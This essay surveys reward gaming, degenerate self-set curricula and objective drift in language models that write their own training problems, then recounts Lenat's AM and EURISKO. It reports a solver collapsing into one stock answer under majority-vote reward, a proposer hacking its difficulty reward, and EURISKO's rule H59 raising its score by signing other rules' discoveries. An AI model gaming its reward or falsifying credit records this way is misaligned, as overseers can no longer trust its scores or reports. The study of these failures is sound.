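# Gaming and drift in AI systems that choose their own training problems

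## How a system comes to choose its own problems

Most machine-learning systems learn from material that people picked, but a smaller class of systems chooses its own problems. Such a system writes a problem, tries to solve it, scores the attempt, adjusts itself according to the score and then writes another problem. The idea goes back at least to AM and EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s and early 1980s. Both were discovery programs, which invent concepts, conjectures or designs and decide which to pursue next. In the mid-2020s researchers began applying the idea in earnest to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and some of these models now write mathematics and programming exercises for their own training.

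Researchers have systems choose their own problems because good problems with reliable answers take skilled people a long time to write. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system more capable than its teachers might have little to learn from the problems they can think of. The risk is like that of letting a student set her own exam. She can raise her mark by learning more or by setting a worse exam, and the mark alone doesn't show which she did.

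### Practice on problems that people chose

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, some procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. When answers are checkable, a machine can assign the reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model by comparing its final answers to mathematics problems with known answers and by running its programs against prepared test cases, so nobody had to read its reasoning. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For these reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned reward models, which are neural networks that estimate how good an answer is, because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

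The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right. It can be a comparison with an answer key, a code executor that runs a program and returns the output, or a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules.

DeepSeek-AI's training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times, 16 in this case. Each attempt gets a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. A positive weight makes the model more likely to answer that way again, and a negative weight makes it less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the model has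 essentially nothing to learn from the problem. A system that writes its own problems therefore has to keep producing ones that it solves only some of the time.

Checking is automatic in this kind of training, but people still choose what the model practises on. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats where the feedback comes from and who determines the tasks as separate matters. When people choose a fixed set of problems, researchers can credit an improvement to the training with some confidence, because the problems haven't changed. But the model never practises on weaknesses that the people who assembled the set didn't think of.

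### The loop

Handing over the choice of problems means adding a second role. The proposer writes problems (some papers say "challenger" or "conjecturer"), and the solver attempts them and trains on them. The roles may belong to two copies of a model or to one model working from two different prompts. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, set out a typical version, in which the exercises ask what a short program will print:

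1. The proposer writes a Python program and an input for it.
2. A code executor runs the program, and the output becomes the reference answer.
3. A data gate, which is a filter on proposed problems, lets the problem into the training pool or keeps it out. The strict gate in this study admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.
4. The solver attempts problems from the pool, and the scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward.
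5. The training algorithm updates both roles, and the proposer writes again.

The resulting changing sequence of problems is a self-set curriculum. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace the approach to 2017 experiments in navigation and control, and before that to programs that improved at board games by playing against themselves. Games are an easier case because their rules determine who won, and questions in ordinary language have no equivalent rules. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that this difference is why proposers go wrong where game-playing programs did not.

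Most systems base the proposer's reward on the solve rate, the share of the solver's attempts at one problem that the verifier judges correct. Rewarding only failures would push the proposer towards unsolvable problems, and rewarding only successes would push it towards trivial ones. Builders therefore use a learnability reward, which they compute from the solve rate to favour problems worth training on. Yang and colleagues give a simple form, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate. If the solver succeeds in 5 attempts out of 10, the reward is 0.25. At 9 out of 10 it is 0.09, and at 0 or 10 it is zero, as GRPO gets no training signal in those cases either. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which poses programming puzzles to itself and checks them by running Python, uses a variant of this reward.

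The formula measures difficulty and treats it as a sign of usefulness. It has no term for whether solving the problem makes the solver better at anything else. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools on tasks they create themselves, acknowledges that its own difficulty estimate "may imperfectly correlate with actual learnability". The process is also circular, because the solver whose results set the proposer's reward has usually trained on that proposer's earlier problems. *False Frontiers* (2026), a study of AI search agents, singles out this shared history for investigation.

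### Marking without an answer key

A Python interpreter can produce the answer to a question about a Python program, but a word problem that the proposer has just made up has no answer key. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. The solver answers the question ten times, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which is treated as correct in training although nothing outside the model has checked it. The solve rate therefore measures the share of attempts that agree with the majority rather than the share that are right.

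A self-consistency reward scores a solver's answer by its agreement with the model's other answers to the same problem. Some versions give 1 for matching the majority and 0 for anything else. The version Pu and colleagues test gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the group, so an answer that appears 12 times in a group of 16 gets 0.75.

Training on majority votes can work well because models tend to be right more often when their answers agree. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on majority votes alone reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true answers for two of their three sets of mathematics problems. But if six out of ten attempts contain the same mistake and the other four are right, training rewards the six wrong answers and not the four right ones, so the mistake becomes more common in the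 next round.

### Three failures

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pu and colleagues note that in the textbook version, one optimiser exploits one fixed measure. In a self-play loop, the proposer learns too and can end up supplying exactly the material on which the solver fails fastest.

Self-gaming is raising one's own score by exploiting the evaluation, without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. For example, a solver rewarded for self-consistency could answer "7" to every question and get full marks, because all its attempts would agree. Shafayat and colleagues saw something very close to this when they trained a model by majority vote on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on separate tests climbed for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward it gave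 itself rose sharply. Its outputs had turned into near-random text followed by the same answer, almost regardless of the question. The researchers add that this is unsurprising, because giving the same answer to everything is an optimal strategy under such a reward.

People had chosen all of those problems. There was no self-set curriculum to go bad, and the gaming happened anyway.

A degenerate curriculum is a self-set curriculum that still earns the proposer its reward but no longer teaches the solver anything useful. For example, a proposer might start setting only twelve-digit multiplications, which the solver gets right about half the time. The answers are marked correctly and the proposer earns the maximum reward, but the solver is only practising arithmetic when it was meant to learn mathematics. Bailey and colleagues saw a curriculum degenerate in theorem proving with Lean. When they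 rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, it moved towards long, convoluted statements, and eventually more than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "this or that or that". These problems did not help the solver prove the theorems the researchers wanted proved. Lean still checked the proofs correctly, so the solver was being rewarded for valid proofs.

Bailey and colleagues fairly describe the proposer as hacking its reward, so self-gaming and a degenerate curriculum overlap for the proposer. They differ for the solver. In the majority-vote run, the problems were fine but the solver's answers were marked wrongly, which a better verifier would have helped with. It would not have helped in the Lean run, where the marks were correct but the problems were worthless.

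A curriculum can degenerate by becoming monotonous as well as by becoming convoluted. *Vocabulary Dropout* reports that proposers settle on a few question templates that satisfy the reward. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, call this "diversity collapse" and attribute it to a model with fixed knowledge repeatedly returning to familiar material. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, compares this to long conversations between copies of a language model, which drift into the same few states whatever the starting topic.

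Objective drift occurs when, over training, what a system in effect pursues moves away from what its designers intended. Suppose a model trains for months on its own programming puzzles. Afterwards, when a user wants help with a letter, the model keeps steering the conversation towards harder programming puzzles, which it never did before. It now pursues something nobody asked for, even though the puzzles it trained on were instructive and correctly marked.

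The model with the stock answer could also be said to have drifted, from solving problems to agreeing. A useful test is whether the new tendency persists without the training reward. If it doesn't, self-gaming is an adequate description. Objective drift also differs from what Yu and colleagues call "concept drift", in which a model's mistakes and biases reinforce themselves until its answers no longer match the facts. That can happen without any change in the model's objective.

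Evidence for objective drift is much thinner than for the other two failures. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, occasionally wrote worrying passages while reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". These passages are a reason to look further, but they don't establish that the model's aim changed. Only a comparison with the same model before training could show whether the training caused the passages.

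### Where a score can go wrong

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, the number the system receives. The two can diverge at several points.

A system may be able to exploit the code that computes its score. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough agent could use it to set its score to any value. In an early, related case, a rule in EURISKO took credit for discoveries that other rules had made.

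The problems that reach the scorer are another weak point, one found only in systems that set their own. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a proposer rewarded for medium difficulty often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, because these look difficult. Scores on such tasks can be meaningless even when the scoring code is flawless. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, a proposer without a data gate wrote programs whose output depended on chance details of how Python orders or displays things, so no prediction of the output was reliably right.

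A solver may also find answers that the scorer accepts for the wrong reasons, as with the stock answer under majority voting. Yang and colleagues cite cases in which language models used as judges gave credit to responses consisting only of punctuation.

Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" for interference with the reward process itself, either with the reward function or with the information that reaches it, and distinguish it from "gaming" a reward function. Self-gaming covers both. The distinction still matters when repairing a system, because fixing one weak point doesn't fix the others. For example, Lean is about as hard to fool as a verifier gets, but it will accept a correct proof of a pointless statement, or of a statement that mistranslates the intended theorem.

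### What kind of evidence there is

A case report, such as an engineer's account of one strange run, proves that something can happen but gives little idea of how often. Builders' reports contain more numbers, but builders decide what to look for. *Tool-R0* reports that reward hacking is rare in its own system, while Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero's gains eventually reverse. Theory can show that a reward design must fail under stated assumptions, but the result applies only where those assumptions hold. Long runs reveal declines that short runs miss, usually without isolating the cause. Identifying causes requires a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one component and hold the rest fixed, but so far these experiments have mostly used small models on narrow tasks. Testing the same model before and after self-training can reveal changed behaviour, but attributing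 the change to the self-set curriculum requires a comparison run on human-chosen problems. Nearly every builder reports higher benchmark scores, but Yang and colleagues point out that these establish only a change in ability, not whether the reward stayed faithful or the curriculum stayed sound.

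## AM: a program that ranked its own research tasks

AM is the oldest of these cases, and most of what is known about it comes from Lenat, who wrote it. Unlike the language models that now write their own exercises, it had no reward and no solver in training, but like a proposer, it kept deciding what to work on next. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) describes giving the program 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as sets, lists, union and equality, along with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It started with no notion of number and never had a notion of proof. It only filled in missing information about its concepts and defined new ones.

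### Concepts, tasks and ratings

AM stored each concept as a frame, a data structure with about 25 named slots for things like definitions, examples, generalisations and conjectures. One slot held the concept's "worth", a number from 0 to 1000. Most slots started blank. A typical task was to work on one slot of one concept, for instance to find examples of prime numbers. With a couple of hundred concepts, around 4,000 such tasks were open at any moment. Each took ten or twenty seconds and a typical run got through about 200, so the results depended almost entirely on which ones AM picked.

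AM kept an agenda of proposed tasks in order of priority. It took the top task, gathered the relevant heuristics and ran them. A heuristic could fill in a slot in a concept, create a new concept or propose another task, which had to come with a reason. If AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic proposed generalising it, because a slightly looser concept might be more interesting. Other heuristics rated how interesting AM's existing concepts were, for example by rating an operation higher if its results were the same kind of thing as its inputs.

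Each reason carried a rating from 0 to 1000, and one formula turned the ratings into a priority:

priority = *r* × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

Here *A*, *F* and *C* are the worths of the action, the slot and the concept. To get *r*, AM squared the ratings of the reasons, added the squares, took the square root, divided by 1000 and capped the result at 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of primes, and its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, so *r* is about 0.648. The worths are 100, 700 and 800, so the bracketed sum is 630 and the priority is 408. The priority also set the task's budget, which was roughly 40 seconds of computing time in this example.

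Lenat wrote each of the formulas that rated the reasons, and AM could not write new ones. He also set the worths of actions and slots by hand, and some of those choices prevented problems. For example, he warns that finding examples has to rate higher than finding specialisations, or AM may keep narrowing a concept long after it is empty. The worths of actions and slots were fixed, but AM could raise the worth of a concept when it found a conjecture.

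Lenat's experiments with the ratings showed that ranking tasks clearly helped AM, though the exact numbers hardly mattered. When he reset every starting concept's worth to 200, AM made much the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Picking at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed it about threefold. Picking at random from an agenda that never dropped a task, with the starting worths also made equal, slowed it at least a hundredfold. When he replaced the priority formula with a simple count of reasons, tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top and AM never reached whole classes of useful ones.

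### From divisors to unique factorisation

The thesis prints a detailed excerpt from one session, starting at task 65. AM had just defined an operation that lists all the divisors of a number and was looking for examples of it. A heuristic that favours extreme cases then proposed looking at numbers with very few divisors. AM found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and all 11 were perfect squares.

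In task 67, AM took the square roots of those 11 numbers, each of which has exactly three divisors. The divisors of 49, for instance, are 1, 7 and 49, and its square root is 7. Every root had exactly two divisors. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

Twelve tasks later, AM was examining the ways to write a number as a product. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM drew 13 conjectures from this one case and tested them on its other examples, and two survived. One was that every number can be written as a product of primes. AM next looked at how many such products each number has and always found exactly one, except for the boundary cases 0 and 1, so it amended its conjecture to cover only numbers above 1. This is the fundamental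 theorem of arithmetic, which AM could state but not prove.

The same approach applied to sums led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM predicted that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". This prediction came from a rule Lenat had written. Because AM had derived primes from division, the rule counted conjectures linking them to multiplication or division as useful, but not conjectures about addition.

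Lenat says he refused to add heuristics that could help in only one situation, and the rule about extreme cases does seem general. AM applied it to the intersection of sets and produced the idea of sets with nothing in common. But the session reads more smoothly than it ran, because Lenat cut tasks that led elsewhere. The task numbers jump from 67 to 79 and from 84 to 106.

### Why the discoveries dried up

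Lenat estimated that a run ended with 25 "winning" new concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers. Some of the losers came in clusters. Late in his best run, which lasted 256 tasks, AM applied function composition to itself and produced many elaborate combinations. It then spent 21 tasks in a row finding and checking examples of what the thesis calls "losing compositions".

Lenat eventually concluded that AM's heuristics had not kept up with its concepts. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) says that the longer AM ran, the further its concepts were from the ones it began with, and the less its fixed set of rules helped. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) shows how this happened. AM looked for guidance on a concept by climbing to more general concepts and collecting the heuristics attached to them. It had no specific advice for pairs of primes that differ by two. AM had defined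 those pairs in terms of primes, primes in terms of divisors, divisors in terms of multiplication, multiplication in terms of addition, and addition in terms of the union of sets, and it found specific heuristics only at that last step. Those heuristics were about sets and contained no common sense about arithmetic, so the share of useless definitions "shot way up", and AM began to study things like numbers that are both odd and even.

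AM could not write the missing rules itself. Lenat had allowed the conditions of a heuristic to be almost any piece of Lisp, the programming language he used, which made heuristics hard for the program to inspect or build. At most, it could fill in a template. For example, it attached a note to the new concept of primes that conjectures linking them to division would be worth attention. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, later added two steps to his model of discovery because of how AM had behaved. These were to form new heuristics occasionally and, more rarely, to change how the program represents its knowledge.

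This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is not clear-cut. Runs ended when the computer ran out of memory, by which time the decline was only just visible. The best test came in the thesis, when Lenat gave AM some concepts from plane geometry without any new heuristics. He called the results "fairly good" and concluded that a new field needed only new concepts. Six years later he reported that AM had soon begun to thrash in geometry too, and that adding heuristics specific to geometry delayed the collapse. That delay supports his explanation, but the later account contradicts his original conclusion that new concepts were enough.

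AM did not game its own rankings, because a heuristic gained nothing when its task reached the top of the agenda and no part of the program adjusted itself to make high priorities more likely. It did have weaknesses that a learning system might have exploited. For example, AM recognised a repeated reason only if the wording was identical, so the same reason in different words could raise a task's priority twice, though only by accident.

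The decline was closer to a degenerate curriculum. AM kept proposing, ranking and carrying out tasks, mostly correctly, but produced less and less of value. It had run out of good heuristics for choosing what to explore. No reward pushed it off course, unlike in the Lean experiment by Bailey and colleagues.

### The program on paper and the program in Lisp

All of this assumes that AM worked the way Lenat said it did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM*, a paper on research methods in AI, that the program's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The paper's introduction, in the version that appears in Partridge (1990), describes a general bad habit. A researcher builds a large program and publishes a theory of why it works. The program's success is then taken as evidence for the theory, even if the code does something different, and nobody examines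 the theory in any other way. For AM, the theory was that a few hundred general heuristics are enough to guide mathematical discovery. If the discoveries depended on special tricks in the code, they would still be discoveries, but they would not support the theory.

The thesis certainly differs from the code. It lists 242 heuristics, but Lenat merged many of them in the code, which had about 150 rules, some of them very large. The thesis also contradicts itself. Lenat writes that AM "received no help from the user" in its best run, but his list of that run's tasks shows that, after AM's own methods proved slow, the user supplied methods for computing square roots, factorisations and divisors, the last of which led AM to primes.

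Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They still held that AM stalled for lack of new heuristics, but they now attributed much of its success to the way it represented concepts. AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp functions, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for one mathematical function often produces another.

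AM got most of the way to counting by deleting one condition from a Lisp definition of list equality. The definition treats two lists as equal if their first elements are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal. One of Lenat's heuristics loosened definitions of this kind by deleting one of the two conditions. Deleting the second left "has the same first element", which is of little use. Deleting the first left a function that works its way down both lists and checks only that they end together, which means they have the same length.

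This also helps explain why AM was hard to repair. Lenat and Brown had expected that a program could discover heuristics the way AM had discovered concepts, by treating them as one more field to explore. That "turned out to be much more difficult", and it became the main problem for EURISKO, AM's successor. A heuristic in AM was a long, tangled piece of Lisp, and a random change to such code usually produces nonsense.

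The reply's large concession affects Lenat's earlier evidence for AM's heuristics. In 1982 he had pointed out that almost half the concepts they proposed were worthwhile, when the share among all possible definitions was negligible. If Lisp accounted for much of AM's success, that rate reflects the language as much as the heuristics. Lenat's experiments with the agenda can't show how much each contributed, because they changed the order of the tasks but not the rules or the language. Removing heuristics one at a time would have been more informative, but he put off doing that systematically until AM was further developed.

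### Haase's cycle

Kenneth Haase, a researcher at MIT, reimplemented parts of AM and EURISKO and reached another explanation for the stall. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes discovery as a cycle in which a program forms new concepts and then uses them as material for the next round. Without that feedback, an operation that combines two concepts at a time can make at most 13,225 combinations (115 × 115) from AM's starting set. When the program reuses the results, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each round. The heuristics choose among them, but they also have to produce concepts that the program can keep using.

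Many of AM's rules produced output that the same rule could work on again. For example, the rule that defines the overlap of two concepts produces another concept, which can overlap with something else. CANONIZE, the operation that got AM from lists to numbers, did not work this way. Given "equal" and "same length", it replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so any two lists of three things became T T T. Lists of T's behave like whole numbers, and Lenat called them numbers. But CANONIZE recognised only a few groupings, all based on simple changes to lists, and its output had no structure left for it to work on. AM used it once. Haase suggests that a better version might have gone on from whole numbers to modular arithmetic, where numbers count as the same if they leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed number.

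He also doubts how much of the discovery was AM's. The program had a peculiar kind of list, and Lenat interpreted lists of that kind as numbers.

To repair AM, Lenat wanted it to write new heuristics for each new field, while Haase wanted rules that could handle what they themselves produced. Haase's diagnosis of CANONIZE is convincing, but his repair was still untested because CYRANO, the program he was building it into, was not far enough along.

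### The recovered code

For decades, outsiders could not check any of this against the original program, because Lenat said he had kept no copy. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame searched for file names mentioned in the thesis and found the code in an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computers. White_Flame describes the discovery in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Stanford's library has also digitised Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp*, a printout from December 1975.

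The recovered files don't quite match the thesis. According to the notes in white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, one file that Lenat names had since been split in two, and another is much newer than the rest and may need to be replaced with an older version. White_Flame reports that someone has run EURISKO, but neither that account nor the notes mention anyone running AM. The recovery has therefore shown that much of the program survives, but not yet whether it behaves as Lenat described.

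For now, most of the evidence about AM is Lenat's own account, and his figures vary. The thesis has AM growing from 115 concepts to about 300, while the 1979 article has it defining about 300 new ones and the 1982 paper about 200. Lenat also judged which concepts were good. His record shows that a program with fixed heuristics could get from sets to prime factorisation, with some help, and that it then wasted more of its effort. It doesn't show how often that would happen with other rules or another starting point, or which of the proposed causes mattered most. Rerunning AM on a modern machine could at least separate two of those causes, because it would soon show whether AM was limited by a lack of ideas or only by its computer's 256k of core memory.

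## EURISKO: rules that raised their own scores

Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976 because he thought AM had run out of useful heuristics and could not write more. The new program could write, score, alter and delete heuristics, so a heuristic's score affected its survival, which had not been true in AM. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that one of the first rules the program wrote got a nearly perfect score by putting its name on other rules' discoveries.

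### Heuristics in small pieces

AM's heuristics were too long and tangled for a program to alter successfully. Over six years, Lenat divided their IF and THEN parts into dozens of smaller slots, each with a narrower purpose, such as testing whether a rule might apply or printing a message. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce workable rules.

EURISKO kept its knowledge in units, which were frames like AM's. It had units for numbers, warships, Lisp functions, kinds of slot and the heuristics themselves. A heuristic for improving operations could therefore try to improve another heuristic, or itself.

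A log that Lenat (1981) saved from a run on 20 March 1981 prints most of one such rule, H1. It recommended making narrower versions of any operation whose results were only occasionally useful, and it worked in four steps:

1. A quick test checked that the operation had a record of past uses.
2. A slower test checked that at least one result of those uses had a high Worth, but that fewer than a fifth did.
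3. If both tests passed, H1 created a conjecture that narrower versions of the operation might do better.
4. It then put a task on the agenda to make some.

H1 was itself an operation with a few good results and many poor ones, so the program applied H1 to H1.

### Worth and credit

As in AM, Worth was a number from 0 to 1000. Some units had two Worth values, one for the thing described and one for the unit itself. In a wargame that EURISKO played, the Worth of energy guns as weapons fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop them. The Worth of the unit describing energy guns fell only from 500 to 400, after the program had spent some time comparing them with other weapons and learned little. The Worth of heuristics depended on their results, and general methods such as hill climbing had low values because they had rarely produced anything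 useful.

A high Worth gave a heuristic more influence. When several rules could apply to a task, EURISKO preferred the one with the highestWorth, other things being equal. In the March 1981 code, H1 set the priority of each task it proposed to the average of its own Worth and that of the operation involved. H1's Worth also made up a quarter of the Worth it gave to each new conjecture. A successful rule could thus pass some of its score on to the tasks and conjectures it created without any cheating.

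To credit the right rules, the program had to record where each unit and task came from. Each unit had a slot for its creator, which held the name of either a person or the heuristic that had produced it. The slot for the energy gun unit, for example, contains the name of Lenat, who made the unit on 4 June 1981 by editing the one for nuclear missiles. Each task on the agenda had a similar tag listing the heuristics that had proposed it.

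EURISKO also replaced AM's single agenda with a separate one for each broad topic, starting with eight. It chose a topic, worked through tasks from that agenda for anywhere from minutes to (rarely) days, and then reviewed the results before choosing again. Lenat wanted it to stay with a topic because a field often yields few discoveries for a while before its next burst. Heuristics could split an agenda that grew too long or merge one that became too short into another. In one run, the program gave the wargame its own agenda, then merged it back into the general games agenda days later, when it had run out of things to try.

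EURISKO represented even its procedure for choosing topics, tasks and rules as a set of units, along with about half of its own functions. Lenat did this so that EURISKO could improve how it worked, but it also gave the rules access to the code that judged them.

### H59

H59 was one of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, and it quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but at first could not understand what it did so well. After close monitoring, he found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

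This is a clear case of self-gaming, because a heuristic's Worth was supposed to reflect its usefulness and H59 raised its own without discovering anything. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, H59 tampered with the information that reached the scoring procedure. According to Lenat, the procedure itself was intact and worked correctly on a false record.

EURISKO could develop rules that raised their own scores without any intent to do so. It made new rules by altering old ones, and an alteration that happened to attract credit would tend to last. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) treats the program as an evolutionary system and compares it with ecosystems and markets. Lenat does not print H59's code or name the rule it came from, so his account does not show which alteration produced it.

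He doesn't give the formula that turned credit into Worth either, but an invented example shows how the trick could work. Suppose rules A, B and C each make 20 valuable conjectures, while rule D makes none but adds its name to all 60. All four start with a Worth of 500. Under the first scheme, each valuable conjecture moves the Worth of every named discoverer a tenth of the way towards 1000. Under the second, the named discoverers split 10 points equally for each conjecture.

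| Rule (invented example) | Conjectures made | Conjectures signed | Worth with full credit | Worth with shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 20 | 20 | 939 | 600 |
| D | 0 | 60 | 999 | 800 |

D scores highest in both columns because it gets credit for every rule's work, while the others get credit only for their own. Sharing the credit lowers the scores of the other rules, which would have reached 700 each without D.

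Punishing failure wouldn't catch D, because D puts its name only on successes. The March 1981 program had a rule that punished failure, H2. It searched for creators of new units whose products had all gone unused, and deleted such a creator once its Worth was 175 or less. Switching D off would expose it, because the other three rules would still make 60 valuable conjectures.

### Why another rule could not police H59

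Lenat found this whole type of trick "particularly difficult to prevent". The heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added. For example, a rule that checked each claim of discovery and struck out the false ones would have been another unit, with its own Worth and creator, which other rules could alter or delete.

Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Data gates in current systems likewise sit outside the model whose problems they filter.

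Protecting the scoring code alone would not have been enough. H59 wrote a false entry in a record where heuristics had a legitimate reason to write, which was to credit rules for their discoveries. The protected layer would also have needed to control those entries, for instance by recording which rule was running when a conjecture appeared. Lenat doesn't describe what the layer contained or whether any later rule got around it.

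Locking code away also took away some of the freedom EURISKO was supposed to have, though this probably mattered little in practice. Lenat reports that the program's attempts to change its own control code always produced bugs, which he attributes to its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. These failures were not gaming, and no rule is known to have benefited from them. Describing the control code in units did help EURISKO detect other problems, such as possible infinite loops and new rules whose "quick" test ran more slowly than their thorough one, which happened many times.

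### Mistakes without cheating

Lenat thought a second bug was even stranger than H59. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment" by the program, a heuristic appeared for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. It was machine-made itself, and EURISKO happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate.

This rule did not game anything, although people tend to tell its story alongside that of H59. It got no credit for marking other rules as bad, and it caused its own deletion. It was an overgeneralisation, perhaps from a fair observation, since many of the program's own rules were bad. The outcome was luck, because if EURISKO had reached the rule last, it would first have deleted every useful heuristic it had written. A protected scoring layer might not have helped, because deleting poor rules was part of the program's normal work.

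The evaluation worked as intended in the case of H12, a heuristic that had succeeded many times. EURISKO had another heuristic for generalising anything with such a record, so it changed the AND between the conditions in H12's quick test to OR, making a new rule, H12′. H12′ passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, but it passed the thorough test no more often and saved no noticeable time.

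EURISKO deleted H12′ and then wrote several rules that would have prevented its creation. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's IF slots. Another was never to generalise the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

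H12′ was an ordinary mistake, and the program corrected it because the second test was independent of the first. H12′ registered as relevant more often, but that did not help it pass the second, more thorough test. EURISKO had no such test for H59, because it had no independent way to check which rule had discovered a conjecture.

A less famous episode came closer to gaming. One of EURISKO's heuristics advised replacing a function with a faster one if the faster one could often do the same job. Lisp's EQUAL checks whether two things have the same contents, while EQ checks only whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster but sometimes gives a different answer. EURISKO went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. A few of the changes were improvements, but most were "downright bugs". The heuristic gave too much weight to speed over correctness. Lenat doesn't report that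 any rule's Worth rose as a result, so this looks like a badly chosen measure that no rule had yet exploited.

### A rule that mostly copied itself

The March 1981 logs show a duller failure that Lenat's paper leaves out. After H1 recommended making narrower versions of itself, other rules altered randomly chosen slots, and many of the changes were trivial. One copy differed from the original only by a missing "a" in its short description. Another had a different setting for how readily it printed messages, and several differed only in having a lower Worth.

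In the run of 20 March, all 87 tasks from 137 to 223 concerned H1 or its copies. AM, by comparison, once spent 21 tasks on its losing compositions. By task 223 EURISKO had made 42 copies, and it had soon begun noting that one after another had no known applications. Over the same stretch, H1's own Worth rose from 705 to 713. The log contains no explanation for the rise, but many of those tasks had a tag crediting H1 or one of its copies.

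The copies affected the agenda too. In another log that Lenat (1981) saved on 24 March, a task to make narrower versions of H1 had one reason and a priority of 709. Soon afterwards, H1 and its copies produced six identically worded conjectures recommending narrower versions of another rule, H5. The task to make those listed 16 reasons and had a priority of 1000. Elsewhere in the logs, a task that lists the same reason twice has a priority exactly 100 points higher than the corresponding task that lists it once. AM could count a reason twice if the wording differed, but EURISKO could apparently do so even when the wording was the same, which would let copies of a rule raise a task's priority by repeating a reason.

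This was close to a degenerate curriculum. The program kept generating high-priority tasks that produced very little, while the rule it favoured gained a little Worth. However, the logs are weak evidence of how EURISKO normally behaved, because they come from debugging sessions. On 20 March, Lenat interrupted the run at task 118, repaired a function and edited two heuristics by hand before letting it continue. He may have been testing the same machinery that produced this behaviour.

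### Loopholes that Lenat wanted

EURISKO's best-known success also came from exploiting a set of rules. In July 1981 Lenat entered it in a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 features to choose, and a fleet could have up to 100 different ships, so no one could try every design. The battles needed little tactical skill, and the better fleet usually won.

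Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO then altered the fleets and had them fight simulated battles lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed several design rules, any of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one was consistent with them, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and tested them in battle. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), based partly on an interview with Lenat, reports that EURISKO ran about 10,000 battles before the first tournament.

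EURISKO arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Almost every opponent had about 20 large ships. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO lost 15 ships and sank 5, leaving it with 81 ships to its opponent's 15. After three more exchanges, it had 46 ships left and its opponent had 1.

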